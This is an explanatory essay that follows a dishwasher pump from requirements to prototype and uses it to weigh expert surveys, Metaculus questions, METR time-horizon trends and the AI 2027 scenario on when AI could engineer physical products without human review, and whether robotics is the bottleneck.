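# When AI Systems Will Engineer Physical Products End to End, and Whether Robotics Is the Bottleneck

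## What end-to-end engineering of a physical product involves

End-to-end engineering of a physical product means taking it from a stated need through requirements, design, analysis, prototyping and testing to a version that a factory can manufacture. In most companies this takes months or years and involves engineers, technicians, suppliers, test laboratories and, for many products, someone who signs off on the result. AI systems can now run calculations and draw some of the parts. Forecasters disagree about when AI systems will manage the whole sequence without human oversight, meaning that no person reviews, corrects or approves the engineering work before anyone uses it. They also disagree about whether robots that can do the physical work must come first.

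People disagree partly because they mean different jobs by "engineering", so it helps to follow one product from start to finish before asking who or what could do the work.

### From a need to a working pump

Turgul designed, built and tested a centrifugal pump for the appliance company Arçelik, to circulate the washing water in a dishwasher (*Design, Construction and Performance Evaluation of a Centrifugal Pump*, 2015). In a centrifugal pump, a motor spins a bladed wheel, the impeller, which throws water outwards into a spiral casing, the volute. The water slows down in the volute, which raises its pressure.

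The need came from energy use, because dishwashers have to stay within legal consumption limits and buyers prefer lower bills. A need like this takes a paragraph to write down, and the usual mistake is to solve a problem that nobody has. Defining it takes more conversation than computing. Getting everyone a product affects to agree on its objectives can be "a long and arduous task", according to *System Design*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook.

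Requirements state the need in numbers. Turgul's pump had to deliver 60 litres a minute at 3,020 revolutions a minute against a pressure of 300 millibars. The flow and pressure determine the useful power that the pump must put into the water, which is 30 watts (0.001 cubic metres a second times 30,000 pascals). At 50% efficiency, the motor shaft would have to supply 60 watts. The danger is leaving out a requirement, since a pump could meet all three of these and still be too loud, cost too much or fail after a year of hot detergent. Writing requirements is desk work, though it often ends with a customer signing the specification.

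At the concept stage, the engineer chooses the type of pump and its rough size. The textbook relation between blade-tip speed and pressure gives an impeller about five centimetres across for these requirements. Turgul ran the iterative calculations in a spreadsheet and compared three ways of drawing the blade curve. All of this happens on a computer, but later refinement won't fix a bad choice at this stage, such as an impeller too small for the required pressure.

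The next step is to build an exact three-dimensional model of the product's parts and assemblies in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The model has to include parts that other companies make, such as motors and seals, so it depends on suppliers' data as well as on the designer. If a catalogue file gives the wrong diameter for a motor shaft, a part designed to fit that shaft will not fit.

No factory makes parts as perfect as those in a CAD model, so the engineer adds tolerances, the permitted deviation of each dimension from its nominal value. In *Computational and experimental analysis of the effects of manufacturing tolerances*, Karlsen-Davies (2017) simulated a regenerative liquid ring pump, in which water passes through the blades repeatedly. Karlsen-Davies varied the gaps between impeller and casing over the range set by the manufacturer's drawing tolerances. The pump's head, which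 is the pressure it generates expressed as a height of liquid, could change by as much as 25%, so two pumps that both matched the drawing could perform quite differently. Setting tolerances requires a computer and knowledge of how precisely a particular supplier's machines can make the parts, and at what price.

Simulation comes next, or more often happens alongside. To simulate the flow of water, engineers use computational fluid dynamics software, which divides the space inside the pump into small cells and solves the equations of motion across them. Finite-element simulation similarly divides solid parts into small pieces to calculate stress, heat or motion. Turgul used simulation to try several shapes before making anything, which saves time and money, but the predictions can be wrong. Karlsen-Davies had three pumps manufactured, and their maker, Gilbert Gilkes & Gordon, tested them.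 The measurements disagreed with the simulation, although they did confirm that the gaps matter, with pressure differing by up to 19% at higher speeds. Karlsen-Davies considered mechanical losses, the tests themselves, surface roughness and the limits of the flow model as possible causes of the discrepancy. A further calculation of how the impellers deform under load led to a recommendation to reduce the largest permitted radial gap by 35%. An AI system that worked from simulation alone would inherit errors like these. Engineers build and measure prototypes because of such errors, though tests of three specimens of one unusual pump don't show how large the errors would be for another product.

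The manufacturing plan names the material, the process for each part, the suppliers, the order of assembly and the inspections. Much of it is design for manufacture, which means shaping each part so that the chosen process can make it at acceptable cost and quality. A moulded plastic volute, for instance, must be shaped so that it can come out of its mould. A computer is enough to write the plan, but only a supplier can confirm it. A plan that looks complete can still fail because the supplier cannot hold a tolerance or needs six months for the tooling.

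Manual work becomes unavoidable at the prototype stage. Turgul's parts were made by selective laser sintering, a form of 3D printing in which a laser fuses powder layer by layer, and they were not ready to use. Orhan Atabey, who is thanked in the acknowledgements, turned the raw prototypes into testable pump parts, helped to align them and stopped the leaks. This work was small, but without it there would have been no test results. Photographs in the appendix show silicone reinforcement on top of the volute and waterproof glue at the inlet hose, neither of which appears in the CAD model.

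Testing has two purposes. In verification, the team checks the product against each written requirement, and in validation, it checks that the product does its job where people will use it. *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, another chapter of the same handbook, treats this distinction as basic. Measuring 60 litres a minute at 300 millibars on a rig verifies the pump, but the team still has to validate that the dishwasher cleans the plates. Turgul reports that the pump reached its performance target with acceptable efficiency. NASA advises its engineers to catch as many errors as possible early and at the lowest level of assembly, since a bad impeller costs far less to fix on a test bench than inside ten thousand dishwashers. Testing needs hands, instruments and a computer, and a bad result sends the team back several stages.

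Certification produces test reports, a technical file and a declaration that the appliance meets the safety and energy rules. It can fail because the product falls short or because nobody kept the evidence. It also involves sign-off, a named person's or body's formal acceptance of responsibility for a design. Who has to give it varies by product. In the United States a licensed engineer can sign off projects, but entry-level engineers need no licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide *Mechanical Engineers*. The bureau's survey profile *Mechanical engineers* found that 22.5% of mechanical engineers had jobs that required credentials in 2022.

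The last stage is production, which yields tooling, trained staff, inspection records and eventually thousands of pumps. Problems arise when moulds wear, a supplier changes a resin, or a seal that survived laboratory tests leaks in a town with hard water. Production requires suppliers and manual work every day, and engineers whenever something drifts out of specification. Turgul's thesis ends before production, as student projects and research prototypes generally do, so a successful prototype is weaker evidence of end-to-end engineering than it first appears.

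### How much of the occupation is desk work

Judging by the pump, most of the stages happen largely on a screen, and national data on mechanical engineers suggest the same. *Mechanical Engineers*, a page in the official US occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists 16 core tasks and gives each a score for importance. The table sorts these tasks roughly by where the work happens. This sorting is not O*NET's, and some of the placings are debatable.

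| Kind of work | Core tasks, with importance out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Desk | Read drawings and reports (83); specify components or modifications (79); recommend design changes to cure malfunctions (69); analyse customers' proposals and specifications (65); help drafters develop a design (62); write performance requirements (57); estimate costs or submit bids (55) |
| Coordination | Confer with engineers and other staff (74); provide technical customer service (62); tell design engineers about customers' problems (59) |
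| Site and shop floor | Investigate equipment failures (69); oversee installation, operation, maintenance or repair (62); develop, coordinate or monitor production (53) |
| Desk and bench together | Research, design, evaluate, install, operate or maintain products (80); do research that tests or analyses performance (61); develop or test models of alternative designs (59) |

Seven of the sixteen tasks are desk tasks, and three more are mostly talking and writing to people. The database's scores for broader activities favour screen work even more. Drafting and specifying devices scores 96 and working with computers 93, against 34 for general physical activity and 28 for handling and moving objects. In answer to a question about time spent using their hands on objects, tools or controls, 65% of respondents said less than half their time, 20% said never, and only 12% said continually or almost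 continually.

A task's importance is a poor measure of the hours it takes, so figures on frequency help. The Voorhees Center's *Mechanical Engineers*, a summary of O*NET data from 2022, reports that engineers do the broad task of researching, designing, installing and maintaining products at least hourly. They coordinate production more than weekly and investigate failures more than monthly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mechanical engineers* for 2025 reports that they sit for 74.2% of the workday and that employers routinely allow 39.9% of them to telework. Workers in general sit much less, according to the bureau's *On average, workers spent 44.9 percent of the workday sitting in 2025* (2026). The bureau counts time as sitting whenever workers can choose to sit or stand, so its figures measure freedom from physical work better than posture.

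These figures cover one occupation, and a product needs several, so they don't show that a computer could do three-quarters of the engineering of a pump. *Mechanical Engineering Technologists and Technicians*, an occupational profile of a neighbouring trade, includes setting up prototypes and test apparatus, running the test equipment, and fabricating or assembling new components. Engineers can stay at their desks because technicians do this work. Engineers do visit worksites, though rarely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes them as going there to gain firsthand knowledge of their designs. An AI system that replaced the desk work would still need a person or a machine to supply what engineers now learn in person.

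### Four levels of automation

For most purposes, four levels are enough to describe how much of the sequence AI does. They differ in whether an engineer checks the design and whether people do the physical work.

1. AI assists an engineer. Software proposes a blade curve or sets up a flow simulation, and the engineer makes the decisions.
2. AI designs and an engineer reviews. The system turns "60 litres a minute at 300 millibars" into a CAD model, drawings and a simulation report. An engineer reads them, corrects them and releases them.
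3. AI designs unreviewed while people build. The drawings go straight to the supplier and the technician. People glue, align, run the rig and return the measurements, but nobody judges the engineering before someone uses it.
4. AI designs, builds and tests. Machines under the system's control make the pump, fit it to the rig and measure it, and the system uses the result to choose the next design. Engineers call an arrangement of this kind a closed loop.

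The first level is old, and practitioners hardly regard it as automation. Mechanical engineers have used CAD for decades, yet in the O*NET OnLine data 40% of them call their job not at all automated and another 29% call it slightly automated. The levels do not form a strict sequence. A laboratory could have robots build and test every design while an engineer approves each one, which would automate the physical work without making the system autonomous. One company might work at level 3 for a plastic bracket and at level 1 for a pressure vessel.

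When "AI does most mechanical engineering" becomes true depends on what the speaker counts as engineering. Someone who counts hours at the desk will call it true at level 2, where the system produces nearly all the models, drawings and calculations and the engineers review them. Someone who cares about judgement will wait for level 3, because until then a person still catches the mistakes. Someone who has spent a career fixing leaking prototypes will wait for level 4. All three could agree on every fact about the technology and still give dates decades apart. They would also differ about whether robots are needed without noticing it, since level 4 requires them by definition and level 2 does not. Whether level 3 requires them is disputed. People will do the building at that level, but a system that has never handled a part may not be able to learn to design well enough to go unreviewed.

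### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that anyone can check has an event, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened), and a date or a probability, preferably both. "AI will design machines by 2030" has a date, but its event is vague and it has no criteria. An invented forecast for the pump is that, by 31 December 2032, an AI system will take a dishwasher pump from a one-paragraph description of the need to a version ready for manufacture. The criteria are that no person alters or approves the design files, an independent laboratory confirms the flow and pressure, a named moulding company accepts the drawings without changes, and the system succeeds in at least eight of ten attempts at different pumps. A forecaster can then attach a probability.

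Without the ban on approval, the forecast would describe level 2, and if it also required machines to assemble the prototype, it would describe level 4. The eight-out-of-ten requirement prevents one lucky run from settling the forecast, which matters because reliability is most of the difference between a demonstration and something a company could use.

Forecasters often give a spread of dates. The median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Quoting only the median hides how wide the spread is, since a median of 2035 can go with a 10% chance by 2028 and a 25% chance that it takes until after 2060. Some forecasts are also conditional, for example on robots being able to assemble small appliances by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives level 4 a 60% chance by 2035 if the condition holds and 10% if it does not, and gives the condition a 50% chance of holding.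 The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%, compared with the 60% that applies only if the condition holds.

The usual way to grade a probability forecast once its date has passed is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. With many forecasts, evaluators can check calibration, such as whether events given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time.

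The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of American mechanical engineers will rise 11%, from 298,500 in 2025 to 332,000 in 2035. This is a point estimate without a probability, but anyone can check it against the actual count in 2035. It does not show which level of automation the bureau expects. Employment could grow even while AI drafts nearly every part, if cheaper design leads companies to develop more products or if reviewing takes many people. The bureau expects automation to increase demand for engineers, who will have to fit more complex machinery into existing systems.

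Employment figures reflect how much AI systems are used, which lags behind what they can do. The capability date is when some system first takes a pump from need to manufacturable hardware, and the adoption date is when half of new pumps reach the market that way. The gap between them depends on price, reliability, compatibility with each company's own files, suppliers' habits, insurance and the law. It could be short for a firm that prints its own brackets and very long for one that certifies aircraft parts. So a forecaster who answers 2030 and another who answers 2045 may not disagree, if the first means success in a laboratory and the second means adoption across the industry.

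## What expert surveys and forecasting platforms say

The forecasts in this section cover either something broader than product engineering, such as every task or every occupation, or something narrower, such as wiring a house. None gives a date for when AI will engineer a product without human oversight, so they bear on that question only indirectly.

A forecast of a broad event sets a latest date for everything the event includes, but not an earliest date. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2042 must also expect them to engineer a pump by then. That forecaster could expect machines to engineer pumps by 2030 and still answer 2042 because some other task, perhaps nursing, will take longer.

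### Four rounds of asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Almost all the questions in the third survey came from the first two, according to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are fairly easy to compare.

AI Impacts collected answers for its newest survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

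*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A separate question concerned full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

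| Year of survey | Responses | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the figure in the first row as 122 years after the 2016 survey, which is 2138. The estimated date by which AI could do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys. Thirteen of those years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the estimate is not very stable. The latest date, 2042, was also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it.

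The choice of respondents matters too. None of the six venues from which AI Impacts drew its names specialises in robotics or mechanical engineering, so most of these researchers have probably never commissioned a mould or tested a pump. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill at forecasting. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at those venues.

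Surveys of this kind can also attract enthusiasts, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out. For example, of the 170 respondents to an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 came from a list of the field's hundred most-cited authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). AI Impacts seems to have avoided such a lopsided sample. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups responded at similar rates. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else did, so a different mix of respondents could change the result.

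The word "unaided" comes close to requiring that no person reviews the work, and "every task" includes gluing and aligning a prototype as well as drawing it. Read literally, 2042 is therefore a latest date only for AI having the ability to reach level 4, where it designs, builds and tests. The instructions also told respondents to ignore aspects of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. A legal requirement that a licensed engineer sign a design might fall under that exclusion, but respondents had to decide that for themselves.

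Another definition is easier to meet without engineering skill. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey whose definition required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET. Because O\*NET covers the whole economy, machines could meet this definition while failing all sixteen core tasks of a mechanical engineer.

### House wiring and the gap between tasks and occupations

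In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, take less than a year to build a system that does it. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

Respondents expected machines to be capable of some physical tasks before some purely intellectual ones. They expected machines to be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years (2040). They gave longer timelines for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years), proving publishable theorems (22 years) and solving long-standing open problems in mathematics (27 years).

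Wiring a house resembles prototype work in that an electrician fits parts into awkward spaces and then has to check that the result works. But electricians install standard components to a written code, while Turgul's pump needed someone to stop leaks in a part nobody had made before. The order of the dates is some evidence against the robotics bottleneck claim, which holds that AI cannot do end-to-end engineering until robots can do the physical work involved. These researchers evidently did not expect manual skill to be the last thing machines would acquire. The evidence is weak, though, because AI researchers know how hard their own papers are to write and may underrate the difficulty of an electrician's job.

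The answers about occupations are consistent with this. Respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in arts and media. Manual trades and engineering were not in the top five.

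Even so, the 2024 respondents put the automation of every occupation 56 years after the automation of every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. They suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
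- People who answered about occupations had just considered four particular jobs, and thinking about a real surgeon may make automation seem further off.
- Some respondents may have answered about adoption, despite the instructions.
- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

Physical work may explain part of the gap between the forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation of labour, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If it did, respondents would be implicitly predicting that robots will trail software by more than half a century. AI Impacts put its questions to random subsets of the same sample, and the people asked about house wiring expected it seven years before machine intelligence and 76 years before full automation of labour, so those 76 years need some other explanation.

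In 2023 the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037. The gap between those dates is ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level.

Smaller choices in survey design and analysis also change the dates. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year in which they would put the chance of machine intelligence at 50%, and asked the other half for probabilities at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first method gave a date 17 years away and the second gave one 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two equally. It then turns each person's three answers into a full probability curve and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement calls.

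For engineering, the question about tasks is a better guide to what machines will be able to do than the question about occupations. The word "occupation" can lead respondents to think about employers, customers and the law, which affect adoption more than ability. Since changing the wording moves the answer by half a century, neither answer is reliable enough to settle a disagreement about robots.

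### A panel's forecast for office work

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the ambiguity about physical work by leaving physical work out. Every month, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters (people who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026.

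The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Here, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047. People often quote these years without the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks. The experts' unconditional chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation between the two dates gives an unconditional 50% chance by around 2057.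 This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

Mechanical engineering would probably count as mainly non-physical, because engineers do little of the work with their hands. A system that met the definition would write requirements, build CAD models and set tolerances better than most professionals. It might still be unable to seal a hose, and an engineer might still review all its designs. The forecast therefore applies mainly to level 2, where AI designs and an engineer reviews, and to the design half of level 3, where nobody reviews. It gives only a latest date for these, because a system must also outperform accountants, lawyers and every other kind of office worker to count as AGI.

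A survey that used a looser definition got very different results. In early October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. The sample is small and the respondents differ from the institute's panel, so the definition alone can't explain the contrast. But "a wide range of tasks" is a far easier standard than "every occupation", and neither includes manual work.

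The institute's experts also disagree with one another, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to this disagreement and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel may be too cautious about software. Its experts expected AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

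The institute also covered robotics in a recent wave of the panel, and an earlier forecast concerned driverless cars. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the median expert expected them to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expected 12%. This is a forecast of adoption, and driving is a poor stand-in for prototype work because a car has to avoid touching things, whereas a technician assembling a pump has to press, align and seal parts without damaging them.

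### Two Metaculus questions and a model car

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a running community prediction. Two of its questions are about when a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one will arrive. In late July 2026, its question list showed medians of 23 August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The four years between them may not be the time that robotics needs to catch up, even though only the general question is known for requiring a robot.

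Both questions are about when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced the system, and both require a single unified piece of software. Metaculus (2023) gives the text of the weak question, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, includes a copy of the general question's criteria.

The general system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges trying to expose it as a machine exchange text, images and audio with it and with people. As usually described, the other criteria are demanding tests of expert knowledge and programming, and the assembly of a complicated model car using suitable robot hardware and written instructions. The weak question, as usually described, requires an easier conversation test, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game, with no robot. The robot is therefore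 only one of several differences between the two questions. Because the general system must meet every requirement, a forecaster who expects the robot task to be met in 2029 and the two-hour test in 2032 would give the same answer as one who expects the reverse.

The full spread of forecasts further weakens the interpretation that robotics is the bottleneck. The figures below are from August 2025 and come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

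| Chance that it has happened | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 January 2026 | 28 November 2027 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 5 June 2030 | December 2041 | 11.5 |

These forecasts put the robotics lag at either two years or more than eleven. Subtracting one median from the other also does not give the typical forecaster's gap, because different numbers of people answered the two questions and many may have answered only one.

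The gap at the median then shrank from 5.2 years to about 4.1 by July 2026 because the weak median moved 16 months later, a change that had little to do with robots. The general median barely moved, from September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 to October 2032 in July. AI systems did not get worse at conversation or exams in that time. Forecasters probably noticed that the weak question stays open until somebody tests one system against every criterion and announces the result, and chose later dates as months passed without such an announcement.

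Manifold's copy of the general question showed an expected date of 2036, but that figure is an average, which a few very late forecasts can raise. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the system meeting Metaculus's criteria would fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI. The percentage means little with so few traders, but the worry is reasonable because developers could train a system for a fixed list of tests.

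If the general question can resolve only after the system assembles the model car, forecasters who give it an even chance of resolving by October 2032 must give the robot at least an even chance of doing the assembly by then. That is decades earlier than one would guess from the AI Impacts date for every occupation. But assembling the car is easier than building a prototype, because a model kit comes with instructions and parts that already fit together, and Turgul's prototype did not.

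## Forecasts from trend lines, scenarios and industry figures

Surveys collect opinions about when something will happen. Forecasters can also get a date from a trend line, by measuring what AI systems can do now and how fast that is improving, then assuming the improvement will continue.

### From 16 hours to a thousand

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the best-known trend of this kind. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals first do most of them to establish how long these take a person. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and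 METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI system's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) found the same long-run rate, 196 days, after testing the newer systems on a larger set of tasks. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

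A design project might occupy one engineer for 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That is 62.5 times as long as 16 hours, so the horizon has to double about six times (2⁶ is 64) to reach it. This would take two years if the horizon doubles every four months, or three and a half years if it doubles every seven.

A system that fails half the time is not much use, though. The invented pump forecast required eight successes in ten attempts, which is closer to the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so it has to double 8.3 times to reach 1,000 hours, which takes 33 months at the faster rate.

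A company that sent designs to its suppliers without review would probably want a success rate much higher than 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR's curve gives a rough value, since the odds of success rise by the same factor each time the task length halves. Going from 16 hours down to 3.1 hours takes 2.4 halvings and raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Raising them to 99:1 takes nearly eight halvings, which leaves a horizon of about four minutes. The 99% horizon would be even shorter if the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours.

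| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 1,000 hours | Date if it doubles every four months | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours or more | 6.0 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 8.3 | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| 99% (rough) | 4 minutes | 13.8 | October 2030 | April 2034 |

The 50% and 80% dates fit level 2, where an engineer reviews the design and can reject a bad one. The 99% dates are closer to what level 3 would require, because nobody reviews the design at that level. So even if engineering followed the software trend exactly, unreviewed design would come years after reviewed design.

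### Why a design project may not follow the software trend

The extrapolation starts at the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the starting point may be too low, and there is no data beyond it to check the next six doublings. METR compared several curve shapes and found that an exponential fitted systems released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so we can't use the good fit to predict when growth will slow down.

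METR's tasks are also much tidier than engineering work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can score. Turgul's project began with a company that wanted a more efficient dishwasher, and no program could have scored whether 60 litres a minute was the right flow to ask for. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

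An average can also hide complete failure on some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, a system with a 1,000-hour horizon could design every bracket correctly but never produce a working pump seal.

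METR found similar exponential trends in horizons for other kinds of work, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Every factor of ten by which mechanical design lags behind software adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months, to the dates above. If the lag is a factor of a hundred, the 50% dates move from 2028–2029 to 2030–2033. Even these later dates assume that design improves as fast as software does, which nobody has established.

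The research institute Epoch AI gives an example of how large such gaps can be. People scored about 73% on a test of simple computer tasks, which took them a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already do programming tasks that take people much longer. They have since improved at using computers. The example is relevant to engineering because a lot of CAD work involves clicking through a graphical program.

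Dividing a project into smaller tasks may avoid the need for a long horizon, but errors add up across the tasks. METR counts only coherent work as a long task, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row would not qualify. Some engineering can be divided this way, such as when a machine needs a hundred brackets that have little to do with one another. If each bracket has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer who checks each part removes most of this problem, which is another reason to expect level 2 well before level 3.

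Finally, a time horizon counts only working hours, and hardware projects spend much of their time waiting. Suppose a pump takes 25 weeks to design and another 30 weeks for prototypes, tests and tooling. An AI system that did the design instantly would cut the project from 55 weeks to 30, making it less than twice as fast. The waiting does not prevent an AI system from doing the engineering, but it slows learning, because a leaking casing shows up only when the prototype arrives. Programming errors show up in seconds, so this delay has not held back the software trend.

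### Robots and factories in AI 2027

Some forecasters think progress will speed up because AI systems will take over AI research. The most detailed account of this is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the version where the leading companies keep racing, a system that codes better than any person arrives in March 2027. By December 2027 there is a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", which would include designing pumps.

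Mass production of robots comes about a year later. In 2028, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the economy and the usual rules do not apply. The leading AI system uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to give human workers detailed instructions for building its factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million new robots a month.

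This order of events contradicts the robotics bottleneck claim. The AI system first works at level 3, with people doing the physical work, and then uses its engineering ability to produce the robots. The scenario also assumes that permission is easy to get. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept the system's recommendations, and the zones remove most of the remaining rules. If regulators and customers behave more as they do now, unsupervised engineering would probably arrive later, even if the scenario is right about what AI can do.

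The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of robot production on comparisons. Countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and a car factory today produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. From this, the project infers that a fully robotic economy could double in about a year, whereas the human economy takes about twenty. The car factory comparison is weak, because a car factory doesn't make its own presses and robots, and it buys its steel and most of its components from other companies. The project itself compares the forecasting problem to asking the inventors of the steam engine when car factories would exist.

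A scenario is also right only if every step in it is right. Suppose four steps each have a 60% chance of happening on time if the earlier ones did: superhuman coding, superhuman ability at everything else, governments that waive the rules, and factories that convert within a year. The chance that all four do is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the robots at the end of the scenario are much less certain than the coding system at the start.

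### Why others expect a longer wait

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks on AI research, such as computing power, from bottlenecks on automating everything else, such as factory construction and regulation. Someone who takes both seriously expects a slow loop that could take decades, in which slightly better AI automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and this allows slightly better AI. AI 2027 rejects the first bottleneck, arguing that better researchers can get more out of the same chips.

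People who disagree about this will disagree about when AI systems will be able to design a pump, but even those who expect a sudden leap have to account for the time it takes to manufacture robots. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, assume that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years. Production would still lag behind ability, because companies can copy software almost instantly, but each robot needs components and a factory to assemble them. The roboticist Sergey Levine guessed in September 2025 that there were probably fewer than 100,000 robot arms in the world of the kind he would want to train. In the AI 2027 scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

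This lag matters much less for the first product that AI engineers at level 4. A development laboratory might need a few dozen robots to assemble and test prototypes, and could buy them without any industrial expansion. A robot shortage would therefore delay adoption across industry far more than it would delay the first success.

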